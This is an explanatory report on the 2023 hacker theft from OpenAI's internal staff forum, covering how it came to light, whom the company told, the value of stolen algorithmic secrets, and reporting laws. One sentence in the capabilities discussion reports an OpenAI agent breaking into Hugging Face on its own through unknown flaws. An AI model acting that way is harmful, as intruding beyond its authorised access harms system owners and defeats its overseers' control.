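# The 2023 OpenAI forum breach and why AI companies disclose or conceal security incidents

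## What happened in the 2023 break-in, and how is it known?

In early 2023 a hacker broke into the internal messaging systems of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and stole details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI's executives told their staff and board, but not the public or the police. *The New York Times* first reported the theft more than a year later, on 4 July 2024. Within three weeks, five US senators had cited the report in a letter asking the company how it protects its models and research from theft.

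The forum breach is interesting mostly because of the silence that followed. An intruder had taken some of OpenAI's research, and the company's executives had to decide whom to tell. Judging that decision requires knowing what they knew, but the public has only one newspaper article, two short statements from OpenAI, and many retellings.

### OpenAI in early 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2023 it operated through a for-profit arm funded by outside investors, chiefly Microsoft, while the nonprofit's board kept control. It became a more conventional for-profit company only in October 2025, when it completed a restructuring, according to Fortune. In 2023 its shares were not publicly traded, so it had no public shareholders to keep informed. Formal authority over the executives lay with the nonprofit's directors, so it matters whether and when the directors heard about the theft.

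OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and quickly became famous. It released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. The break-in happened in the same few months, but neither OpenAI nor the *Times* has said whether it came before or after GPT-4's release. It is therefore unclear whether the employees on the forum were discussing a product that was already public.

Distinguishing two kinds of property helps show what the hacker did and did not get. The first is the model weights. A language model is a very large calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. In training, engineers run text through the model, and a program repeatedly adjusts those numbers to make the model better at predicting the next word. The final numbers are the weights. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model on suitable hardware without paying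 for the training.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to design and train a model, such as which mix of data works or which promising ideas failed. They are distinct from the model's weights and code. Engineers write this knowledge down in documents and in messages to each other, so a thief can steal it from a chat system without access to the weights.

### From the intrusion to the newspaper

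Nearly all public information about the intrusion comes from one reporter. Metz (2024), in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*, relied on two people familiar with the incident who spoke on condition of anonymity. Other newspapers reprinted his article, including the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, which published a full version as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

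By that account, the hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details from discussions in a forum where employees talked about the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI "houses and builds its AI". According to Metz's subheading, the breach also did not expose the code behind those systems. Metz does not mention model weights by name, but a company keeps its weights where it houses and builds its models, so his account implies that the hacker did not reach them.

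In April 2023, executives told employees about the incident at an all-hands meeting in the company's San Francisco offices. They also informed the board, on a date Metz does not give. According to his article, they decided not to make the news public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also thought that national security was not at risk, because they took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to a foreign state. OpenAI did not report the break-in to the FBI or to any other law enforcement agency.

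The public did not learn of the breach for over a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, had sent the board a memo criticising the company's security. In June 2024 he mentioned a "major security incident" at OpenAI in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, but did not say what it was. Metz's article appeared a month later, and Metz took the remark to refer to the forum breach.

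OpenAI then made two statements on the record. In the first, spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told Metz that OpenAI disagreed with Aschenbrenner's descriptions of its security and of "this incident" in particular, which she said the company had dealt with and reported to its directors before he arrived. The second was an email to a trade website, quoted by Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. In it, an unnamed spokesperson wrote that the company had told its board and employees "last year", had "identified and fixed the underlying issue", and was continuing to invest in security.

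### Whom OpenAI told

| Who | Did OpenAI tell them? | When | On whose word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Yes | April 2023, at an all-hands meeting | Two anonymous sources, in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser text; OpenAI confirmed the year to Jackson |
| Board | Yes | In 2023, before Aschenbrenner joined; exact date not known | The same two sources; OpenAI on the record, to both Metz and Jackson |
| Customers and partners in general | Not known | Not known | The two sources said only that the hacker took no information about them |
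| Microsoft | Not known | Not known | Nobody has addressed it publicly |
| Law enforcement, including the FBI | No, as of July 2024 | Does not apply | Metz, who credits the statement to no one |
| The public | No | Learned of it from the *Times* on 4 July 2024 | The two anonymous sources, on the decision to stay silent |

Microsoft was both a partner of OpenAI and its main investor, and it was paying for much of the research. The sources mention partners only when describing whose data the hacker took, so it remains unclear whether anyone at OpenAI told Microsoft about the breach.

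Bourgeois placed the notice to the board before Aschenbrenner's arrival, which narrows its date a little. According to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team when it was new. OpenAI announced that team, set up to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, in July 2023. If Bourgeois is right, the directors heard in roughly the first half of that year. It remains unclear whether they heard before or after the staff did.

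It is also unclear what the directors were told, since "informed" could mean a full written account or one line in a conversation. Helen Toner, a board member until November 2023, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and that she "was used to" the board not being informed about things, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Her testimony about ChatGPT does not contradict OpenAI's statement about the forum breach, but it is a reason to want a director's account of what the board was told, as well as the company's.

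### How solid the account is

Metz's story relies on two anonymous sources, which is weak evidence, and they may not have known about the hack first-hand. Metz does not say what jobs they held or how they knew. If both learned of the theft at the April meeting, they can confirm only what the executives said about the hacker. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) touches on this when it says "we must assume" the breach was no worse than OpenAI told its employees. Nobody outside the company has been able to check that assumption.

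When the *Times* ran the story, it was suing OpenAI over the use of its articles in AI systems, as Metz discloses. A suspicious reader might discount the story because of the lawsuit.

OpenAI's own statements remove most of that worry, at least about the core of the story. The company had every reason to deny the report of a break-in if it was false, but it confirmed the incident, that it had told its board and employees in 2023, and that there was an underlying problem to fix. Bourgeois disputed how Aschenbrenner had characterised the incident but, in the remarks Metz quotes, did not deny that it took place.

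The other details have weaker support. Neither statement mentions a forum, a hacker, stolen design details, customer data or the FBI. The limits of the damage and the reason for not disclosing the breach publicly come from the two anonymous sources. Metz gives no source for the belief that the hacker was a private individual, or for the fact that OpenAI never contacted law enforcement, though both may well have come from the same two people. Later writers refer to "OpenAI's explanation", but none of this coverage quotes OpenAI giving that explanation.

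Metz interviewed Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security. He quoted Knight on the need to hire talented people from everywhere and on OpenAI's investment in security since "years before ChatGPT", but not on the break-in.

The story is not better supported because many outlets carried it. Reuters, in a dispatch published by Insurance Journal as *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), relayed the *Times* report and noted that OpenAI had not immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. Apart from Jackson's email, the other news reports on the breach discussed below repeat the same *Times* article.

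### Two texts of one article

The article exists in more than one version, and the differences concern disclosure to the board. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), printed in Malaysia, matches the Honolulu text almost word for word but omits the clause in which executives inform the board. It also omits the end of Bourgeois's statement, where she says that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and shared it with the board before Aschenbrenner arrived.

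In the Honolulu text, the directors already knew about the breach when Aschenbrenner sent them his memo. The Malaysian text mentions the executives telling the staff, but doesn't mention the board until it receives the memo. Anyone who read only that version would naturally conclude that a worried employee had gone over his bosses' heads to directors who knew nothing.

The *Times* seems to have added the two passages missing from *The Star*'s version after hearing from OpenAI, since both concern the company's notice to its board. An editor in Malaysia could instead have cut them for length, but *The Star* kept far more dispensable material, including passages on open source software and Chinese AI talent. If the *Times* did add them, it did so quickly, because the *Independent*'s report already includes Bourgeois's full statement and is timestamped 12:18 a.m. on 5 July in London, when it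 was still the evening of 4 July in New York. The longer text is the better one to rely on, since Jackson separately obtained OpenAI's confirmation that it had told the board.

### Was the podcast about the same incident?

Aschenbrenner told Patel that he wrote his security memo in 2023 and showed it to colleagues and a few leaders. He said that "a few weeks later, a major security incident occurred", which prompted him to share the memo with members of the board. By his account, the incident happened while he worked at OpenAI. But according to the company, in Bourgeois's statement, the forum breach was over and had been reported to the board before he started. Metz does not pursue this difference in timing.

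The two accounts cannot both be true of a single event. The April 2023 meeting fits the company's version, since it took place about three months before OpenAI announced the team that Aschenbrenner joined. But OpenAI had an interest in that version because it makes a critic look ill-informed. Aschenbrenner may have simplified the order of events in conversation, or may have been thinking of when he found out. There may also have been a second incident that nobody has identified. In that case both accounts could be true, but no other evidence supports it.

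Patel's transcript does not settle whether the "major security incident" Aschenbrenner described was the forum breach. The transcript originally linked the phrase to an item, but a footnote now withdraws the link because the item "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to", and gives no replacement. It is safest to treat the podcast as a possible first hint of the forum breach and not to use Aschenbrenner's description as evidence of what happened in it. Blaze Media's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023, raising questions about foreign actors* treated the two as the same incident and attributed the phrase to the *Times*, but the phrase is Aschenbrenner's and appears in neither reprint of Metz's article.

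### Mistakes in the retelling

Several other errors have spread through the secondary coverage, and some of them change the story.

The breach occurred in early 2023. Bedigan (2024) wrote in the *Independent* article *Hacker infiltrated OpenAI’s messaging system and ‘stole details’ about AI tech* that it occurred "earlier this year", meaning 2024. That date can't be right, because Bedigan wrote later in the article that executives told staff about the breach in April 2023.

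Errors about April 2023 are subtler. It is the date of the staff meeting and the only firm date known for the affair before 2024, so writers tend to assign other events to it. Verdict's *Hacker stole OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023* (2024) says executives learned of the intrusion that month, which would make their disclosure to staff look prompt. There is no public date for when they learned of it, and they could have waited days or months before telling staff. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024) says the board was also told at that meeting, which Metz does not say.

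Later reports also changed the account of the executives' reasons. Metz wrote in consecutive sentences that the executives did not see a threat to national security and that the company did not inform the FBI, but he did not say that one led to the other. Jackson linked the two with "because" and Bedigan with "as such", and they are probably right about the connection. Hollingworth (2024), in *2023 OpenAI hack revealed*, wrote that the executives based their reasoning on the fact that the hacker had missed the systems hosting the company's AI. Metz reported that fact but did not present it as a reason. SecurityWeek attributed to the company the claim that the hacker had reached neither source code nor customer data. OpenAI said nothing about either in its statements to Metz and Jackson.

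### What remains unpublished

Neither Metz's article nor OpenAI's two statements explain how the hacker got in. A stolen password, a flaw in the messaging software and a configuration mistake would all fit the phrase "underlying issue", but would reflect very differently on the company. The article and statements also don't name the forum's software, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI ran it or rented it from a supplier. If OpenAI rented it, the supplier's other customers might have had the same problem.

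Nobody has said how long the intruder had access or how OpenAI noticed. The latter bears directly on attribution, which means working out who carried out an intrusion and for whom. An intruder who writes to the company to boast or ask for money gives investigators much more evidence than one who leaves only traces in a server's logs. OpenAI's executives reportedly concluded that the hacker, whose identity is unpublished, was a private individual. The public does not know whether the hacker contacted the company or left only traces, or whether OpenAI brought in outside investigators.

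The senators' letter did not fill these gaps. Senator Schatz's office (2024) published it on 22 July, signed by Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King. They set a deadline of 13 August and asked what protocols OpenAI had, or planned, to stop foreign adversaries and others from stealing a model, research or intellectual property, citing the *Times* report beneath that question. They also asked whether employees had raised cybersecurity concerns. The senators did not ask who the hacker was, how the hacker got in, or why the company had kept quiet.

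The amount taken is also unknown. Metz wrote that the hacker "lifted details from discussions", which could mean reading a few threads or copying the whole archive. Verdict restated this as stolen conversations, a stronger claim than Metz's wording supports. Metz does not name any model, method or project that the stolen details concerned.

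## What could a rival learn from stolen staff discussions?

Nobody has published what the hacker read in OpenAI's forum, so we can only ask what such discussions usually contain that ChatGPT users cannot see, and how much they would help a competitor.

### What users cannot see

Outsiders can work out some of a company's ideas by watching its products. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Once one company sold such a model, its rivals could see that the idea worked. But a small trick that makes training more stable can't be seen in the product, so a rival has to discover it independently or hear about it from someone who knows.

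Engineers often discuss tricks like that. They also discuss architecture, the layout of the calculation inside the model, including whether to use a "mixture of experts", in which each piece of text passes through only part of the model, saving computing power. They argue about how much computer code and how many books to include in the training data, and which web pages to throw away. They compare training settings, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. They also talk about plans, from which a rival could learn where the company expects the next gains.

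Accounts of failed experiments may be the most useful part of stolen staff discussions. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million in computing. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, that figure left out the earlier research and trial runs, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The hardware had other uses too, but the gap gives some idea of how much a company spends before it knows what to train. A rival that learned what had failed could avoid some of that spending.

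Aschenbrenner gave Patel a historical example in which a single line from Enrico Fermi's notes could have corrected the German reactor programme during the Second World War. Faulty measurements had led German physicists to think that graphite would not work in a reactor, so they turned to heavy water, which was the wrong choice. In the United States, Fermi found that graphite did work, and colleagues talked him out of publishing the result.

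OpenAI was keeping technical details about its models secret at about the time of the forum breach. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, covers the model's exam results at length but omits its size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing, the dataset and the training method. The company cited competition and safety. We can't infer from this that the forum contained any of these details, but if it did, OpenAI's decision to withhold them suggests that it thought they would be useful to a rival.

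The same report explains only part of how OpenAI's engineers predicted GPT-4's final error rate from much smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. They used the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computing power used in training, L is the model's error in predicting text, and c is the error that remains however much computing power is used. The report omits the values of a, b and c and the training recipe behind them. With both, a rival could estimate the error rate it would reach on a given budget and notice early if its own training run was going wrong.

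### Stolen weights and stolen know-how

In 2023 and 2024, research on AI theft concentrated on model weights. RAND published an interim report on the subject in 2023, followed by the final version, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024). The final report identified 38 distinct ways to attack and set out five levels of security, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a policy paper, quotes the RAND team as putting weights first because they combine the results of expensive computing, data collection and algorithmic work.

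The successor to the 2024 report, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, appeared in July 2026 and covers know-how. It lists 44 ways to attack and keeps the five-level scheme. Companies can keep weights on servers and off laptops, as the 2024 report recommended, but engineers have to discuss ideas to do their jobs. The new report therefore mainly recommends dividing up knowledge so that each group sees only what it needs. An open discussion forum does nearly the opposite, though nobody has said how many of OpenAI's staff could read the one that was breached.

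Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without any researchers and retrain it for new purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the thief would also escape the legal and commercial pressures that push companies to release models safely. The report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

Stolen weights, however, go out of date as other models improve. The trade site Tech.co, in *OpenAI Leader* (2026), reported a belief that open models, many of them Chinese, are only a few months behind the best commercial ones. A copy of a 2023 model would now give a thief very little that they couldn't download for free.

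A thief who steals algorithmic secrets still has to train a model, which takes a large stock of chips, suitable data and people who can manage a big training run. But the thief can apply the secrets to every model that follows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. A company that had learned the technique before its publication could have improved every language model it later trained. Aschenbrenner told Patel that, in OpenAI's published tests, the technique raised people's ratings about as much as making the model 100 times larger.

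A thief now depends less on skilled staff than in 2023. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that AI systems can now automate a major component of AI research and development. They can presumably do some of this work for a thief. Chips are harder to replace, but a thief without them can still sell the secrets to someone who has them.

### How much is a secret worth?

AI companies often measure an improvement by how much more they can do with the same computing power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that frontier developers regularly find small gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes about 2 times, and very occasionally about 10 times. Byrnes (2026) quotes this passage in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and doubts the yearly total that Amodei draws from it, but individual gains of this size do exist. For example, *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes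 Muon, a method of adjusting weights that cut the training time of a small public test model by 21% in October 2024, a gain of about 1.26 times. Muon's inventors published it, so rivals did not have to steal it.

Here is a hypothetical example. Suppose a stolen forum archive contains five independent improvements, each of which makes computing power go 1.3 times as far. Together they give

1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 3.7.

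The thief can now train a model for about $27 million that would otherwise have cost $100 million, a saving of $73 million.

Now suppose that other researchers soon publish three of the five. Any competitor can then use those three, which together cut the training cost by a factor of about 2.2, and train the same model for about $46 million. The thief still pays $27 million, so the theft now saves only $19 million. The two that remain unpublished give the thief an advantage of 1.3 × 1.3, or a factor of about 1.7.

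Even 3.7 times is probably too high, because improvements overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested a set of well-known improvements on small models. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, but the improvements together gave only 7.9 times. If the five improvements in the example overlapped to the same degree, their combined gain would be about 2.4 times.

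Gundlach and colleagues also estimated that two changes account for most of the efficiency gains they could trace up to 2023: the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and quantity of data. Researchers had published both by 2022, so a rival didn't need to steal them. Both also improve efficiency more at larger scale, so a thief with few chips gets less out of ideas like these than a giant company does.

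How long a gain of 3.7 times would last depends on how fast everyone else improves, and estimates of that rate vary widely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a figure of about 3 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6 times, with results ranging from 1 to 50. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10 times, much of it from better data. Byrnes argues that, apart from the transformer itself, core training methods have improved by less than 10 times in total since 2018, or about 30% a year. The table shows how long a rival improving at each rate would need to catch up without stealing anything.

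| Estimate | Gain per year | Time to gain 3.7 times |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes (core training methods only) | 1.3 times | 5 years |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | 3 times | 14 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 9 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 7 months |

Fast algorithmic progress is a reason to guard secrets closely, and people usually cite it as one. It also means that any particular secret soon loses its value if rivals are making the same progress. Aschenbrenner's case depends on the claim that rivals would not make the same progress.

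### The argument in 2024

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Lock Down the Labs*, argued that algorithmic secrets matter to national security at least as much as model weights, and were "arguably even more important right now". Until a couple of years earlier, he wrote, AI companies had published nearly everything, which is why so many of them had good models. The leading American companies had since stopped, so he expected their discoveries to accumulate out of rivals' reach. He thought this lead could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power, if the companies could keep their secrets. By comparison, he estimated that US export controls on chips raised Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold.

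His larger figures describe several years of accumulated secrets, so they can't be applied to one forum in early 2023. He was mainly concerned about the next set of methods, especially reinforcement learning, which he expected to keep AI improving despite a coming shortage of new training text. He wasn't very worried about the models of the day, and wrote that stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe for training it would not do much for the Chinese government.

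Patel asked why Chinese researchers couldn't think of the key idea themselves if it fits on the back of a napkin, and what there is to copy if it depends on a few people's intuition. Aschenbrenner replied that there are layers: a basic approach that takes a moment to explain, many details that matter, and the practical skill of running huge training jobs. He expected China to master the practical skill unaided. When Patel asked why it would manage that and not the new methods, Aschenbrenner said "I don't know" and told the story about graphite.

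Later events favour Patel's view. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months while using less training compute. DeepSeek then published its method. This does not rule out a leak, but rivals can evidently close such gaps much faster than the two years Aschenbrenner had predicted a well-guarded lead would last.

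Others in 2024 thought the danger was small. Metz wrote, in the text published by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, that there was "not much evidence" that the AI of the time posed a significant risk to national security. He cited studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others which found that AI was not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Metz that it would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned her company's latest technology. She said it might help a bad actor "down the road", but called that speculative. According to Blaze Media, TechCrunch considered the forum of minor value compared with models in progress, internal systems and secret roadmaps. That is fair about the models, but employees discussing the latest technology may well have been discussing the roadmap.

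These views conflict less than they seem to, because Metz and Amodei were judging the systems of 2024, while Aschenbrenner was making a forecast. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes Nevo, of the RAND team, as finding it "eminently plausible" that models would matter greatly to national security within two years.

The forecasters were right about capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Tech.co reported that in 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face by itself, using previously undiscovered flaws. The comparison with search engines no longer holds, and a theft of a frontier developer's weights or recipes today would be far more serious than one in 2023. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judged that companies and governments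 probably neglect the security of these recipes, or algorithmic secrets, more than that of weights.

### The 2023 theft

None of this makes the forum breach more dangerous in hindsight, because a training recipe from early 2023 would not produce a 2026 model, and better methods have long since been published.

At worst, the hacker learned much of how to build GPT-4 at a time when few companies could match it, which would have been a serious commercial loss for OpenAI. But the hacker may have read only staff conversations about details that became public within the year. It is harder to argue that the breach harmed national security, since even Aschenbrenner thought the important secrets were still to come.

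A private individual acting alone could have done little with such material. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the computers used for GPT-4 were worth roughly $500 million, and that renting them for the training run would have cost about $100 million. The harm therefore depended mostly on whether the hacker passed the material to someone who could afford that much computing, and nobody has said whether OpenAI knew if that had happened.

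Stolen information like this also loses value as rivals catch up. If rivals were improving about threefold a year, the advantage in the hypothetical example would have lasted 14 months. Whatever the hacker took was worth the most in the spring of 2023, while OpenAI's executives were deciding whom to tell. It had probably lost most of its value by the time the public found out, 15 months after OpenAI's staff did.

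## Did the law of 2023 require OpenAI to report the theft?

The law probably did not require OpenAI to report the theft. In early 2023, a private American company generally had no legal duty to tell anyone that a hacker had stolen its research. The reporting laws in force protected people whose personal information had leaked, and according to the published account, this hacker took design details. Outsiders can't be certain, because they don't know everything the stolen messages contained or what OpenAI had promised in its contracts.

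Four general laws are relevant. All 50 states have breach notification laws, and this section uses California's as the example. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's privacy law. The other two are American federal measures that can apply even when a hacker takes no personal data. One is a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public. The other is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), under which companies will report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

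| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Did the reported facts meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's breach law | An unauthorised person acquires listed kinds of personal information | In 2023, "without unreasonable delay"; since January 2026, 30 days | Affected residents, and the state attorney general if there are more than 500 | No, unless the messages held such information |
| GDPR | A security breach affects personal data that the law covers | 72 hours for the regulator, where feasible; "without undue delay" for individuals | The regulator, unless risk to people is unlikely; the individuals too, if the risk is high | Probably not, because the law probably did not cover OpenAI's staff forum |
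| SEC incident rule | A company that reports to the SEC decides that an incident is material | Four business days after that decision | The public, through an SEC filing | No: the rule did not exist yet, and OpenAI was private |
| CIRCIA | A covered company reasonably believes that a serious incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA | No: the reporting duty had not begun, and still hasn't |

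### Laws about personal data

California's law, in the version in force during the forum breach, applied when an unauthorised person acquired a resident's unencrypted personal information. Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022) reproduces the text, which defines personal information by a fixed list. A name counts only together with something sensitive, such as a Social Security number, a passport number, medical information, or a bank account number with the code needed to use it. A username or email address counts if the password comes with it. The list does not include training recipes.

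The two sources in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser text ruled out the theft of customer and partner data but did not mention employees, whom the law protects equally if they live in California. People use workplace messaging systems to share passwords for shared accounts, passport details for visa paperwork and reasons for taking sick leave. If the hacker copied material like that, OpenAI probably owed the affected employees a notice. The all-hands meeting in April 2023 would not have satisfied the statute, which requires a written or electronic notice titled "Notice of Data Breach" with prescribed headings.

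There is no evidence that this happened. Even if it had, the public might not have heard about it, because a company had to send a copy of its notice to California's attorney general only if it was notifying more than 500 Californians. OpenAI had a few hundred employees at the time.

California has since set firmer deadlines. From January 2026, companies must notify residents within 30 days of discovering a breach, though they may take longer if police need the delay or they are still working out the breach's scope, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025). In larger breaches, they must also tell the attorney general within 15 days of notifying residents, as Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements* explains. State senator Melissa Hurtado, who wrote the amendment, argued that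 without deadlines people might wait a year or more to learn of a breach. Her bill did not extend the law to trade secrets.

The GDPR defines personal data much more broadly, as any information about an identifiable person. Forum posts with employees' names on them would qualify. But the GDPR applies to a company with no European establishment only when it handles data in connection with offering goods or services to people in the EU or monitoring their behaviour. OpenAI did not announce its first offices abroad, in London and Dublin, until later in 2023. Its San Francisco engineers' posts to each other had little to do with offering ChatGPT to Europeans, so the GDPR probably did not cover them.

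If an engineer had pasted a European user's conversation into the forum to discuss a fault, the GDPR would probably have covered that message. But the sources said the hacker took no customer information, which makes this unlikely. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the duty to report breaches, so that companies would have to notify regulators only of high-risk breaches and would have 96 hours to do so. A theft of research would be even less likely to require a report under that proposal.

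### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

OpenAI did disclose another incident that spring. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their sidebar. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline the same day and published an explanation on 24 March.

The cause was a bug in an open source library that ChatGPT used to fetch user information from a fast data store. If the system cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer could stay in the connection and go to the next person whose request used it. OpenAI wrote that the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email addresses, payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. The company said it was contacting the people affected.

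OpenAI's executives told their staff about the forum breach within six weeks of that post. So in one season the company published a detailed account of an accident that mostly revealed chat titles, but did not publicly disclose a deliberate theft of its research. Laws triggered by personal data encourage this pattern, because under them the duty to report depends on whose information leaked, regardless of how much it was worth.

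The law may explain only part of why OpenAI handled the bug and the forum breach differently. California's law probably did not require OpenAI to notify anyone about the bug either, since four digits and an expiry date are not a card number with its security code. The GDPR is more likely to have required notification, because OpenAI was offering ChatGPT to Europeans and the bug exposed their names and email addresses. OpenAI also had a practical reason to disclose the bug, because users had seen the strange titles and were posting screenshots, whereas nobody outside the company could see the forum breach.

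A company that discloses an incident publicly may still have to notify the regulator. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company had not notified it of the March 2023 bug, which OpenAI had disclosed publicly. OpenAI appealed, so the fine should not be taken as a settled reading of the law.

### The SEC rule

The SEC (2023) adopted its incident rule on 26 July 2023, about three months after OpenAI's all-hands meeting. The rule applies to registrants, which are companies that must file reports with the SEC, usually because the public can buy their shares. A registrant must disclose any cybersecurity incident it determines to be material, meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The registrant discloses it on Form 8-K, the form for news that can't wait for the next regular report. The US attorney general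 can delay the disclosure if making the incident public would endanger national security or public safety.

The SEC's rule does not treat personal data differently from other information. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, compared losing "millions of files" in a cybersecurity incident with losing a factory in a fire. A theft of algorithmic secrets could therefore qualify. But no company had to file these reports before 18 December 2023, and OpenAI was not an SEC registrant. Microsoft was, but the rule covers incidents on systems that a registrant owns or uses, so it would not normally cover a break-in at a company Microsoft had invested in.

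Even if OpenAI had been publicly traded, it might have stayed silent under today's rule. The four-day deadline starts only when the company decides that an incident is material, a decision it must make without unreasonable delay. There is a good argument that the breach was material, because unpublished research was much of what made OpenAI valuable. But executives who believed that one private individual had read some staff discussions could have concluded in good faith that investors would not care.

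The rule has recently begun to matter for frontier developers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October 2026. The SEC declared it effective on 18 November, and Anthropic (2026) expected trading to begin the next day. Like any other public company, Anthropic must now report material incidents and describe in its annual reports how it manages cybersecurity risks.

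OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidential paperwork for a share offering but had not decided when to go ahead (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). A confidential filing does not require a company to report incidents. That duty starts once a registration takes effect.

Going public could in principle lead a company to disclose older incidents too. A prospectus must not mislead investors about material risks, and describing a break-in as something that might happen can be misleading if one already has. In October 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing such risks as hypothetical when it knew of actual intrusions. But a theft of early 2023 research, most of it surely out of date, would probably not be material to OpenAI, which O'Brien reports is valued at $852 billion.

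The SEC may also drop the rule. In April 2026, five trade associations, mostly representing banks, asked it to rescind or considerably narrow the incident rule and the related annual disclosures, according to Gharia's *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (2026). SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) reports that they had already petitioned the SEC about the rule in May 2025.

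### The critical infrastructure law

CIRCIA is older than the forum breach. It became law on 15 March 2022, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). But Congress left the details to CISA, and companies don't have to comply until CISA's rule takes effect.

CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for a final version. It then planned to publish in May 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA delays cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure*, but missed that date too. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. At that point, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. An AI company that suffered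 the same theft that day would have had no more duty to report it to CISA than OpenAI had in 2023.

The final rule will probably cover the large AI companies, whether or not they are publicly traded. CIRCIA applies to 16 sectors that the government treats as critical infrastructure, including information technology but not AI. The 2024 proposal would cover nearly any company in those sectors that is too big to count as a small business. That could still change, since CISA had not released the final text when Wiley published *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* in October 2026, and the firm listed the scope of covered companies among the points still worth lobbying about.

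It is harder to say whether the forum breach would count as a reportable incident. The 2024 proposal includes a "substantial loss of confidentiality", but OpenAI could have argued that its loss was not substantial. The proposal also includes unauthorised access gained through a compromised cloud provider or other supplier, so it would matter how the hacker got into OpenAI's messaging systems, which OpenAI has never published. Any report would have gone to CISA in confidence, so the public would still have learned of the breach from the newspaper.

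### Calling the FBI

No general American law requires the victim of a hack to tell the police or the FBI, and many victims, like OpenAI, don't. In January 2023 the FBI revealed that it had spent seven months inside the network of Hive, a gang that locked organisations out of their computers and demanded ransoms, and could see whom the gang had attacked. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said only about 20% of the victims had reported the problem to law enforcement.

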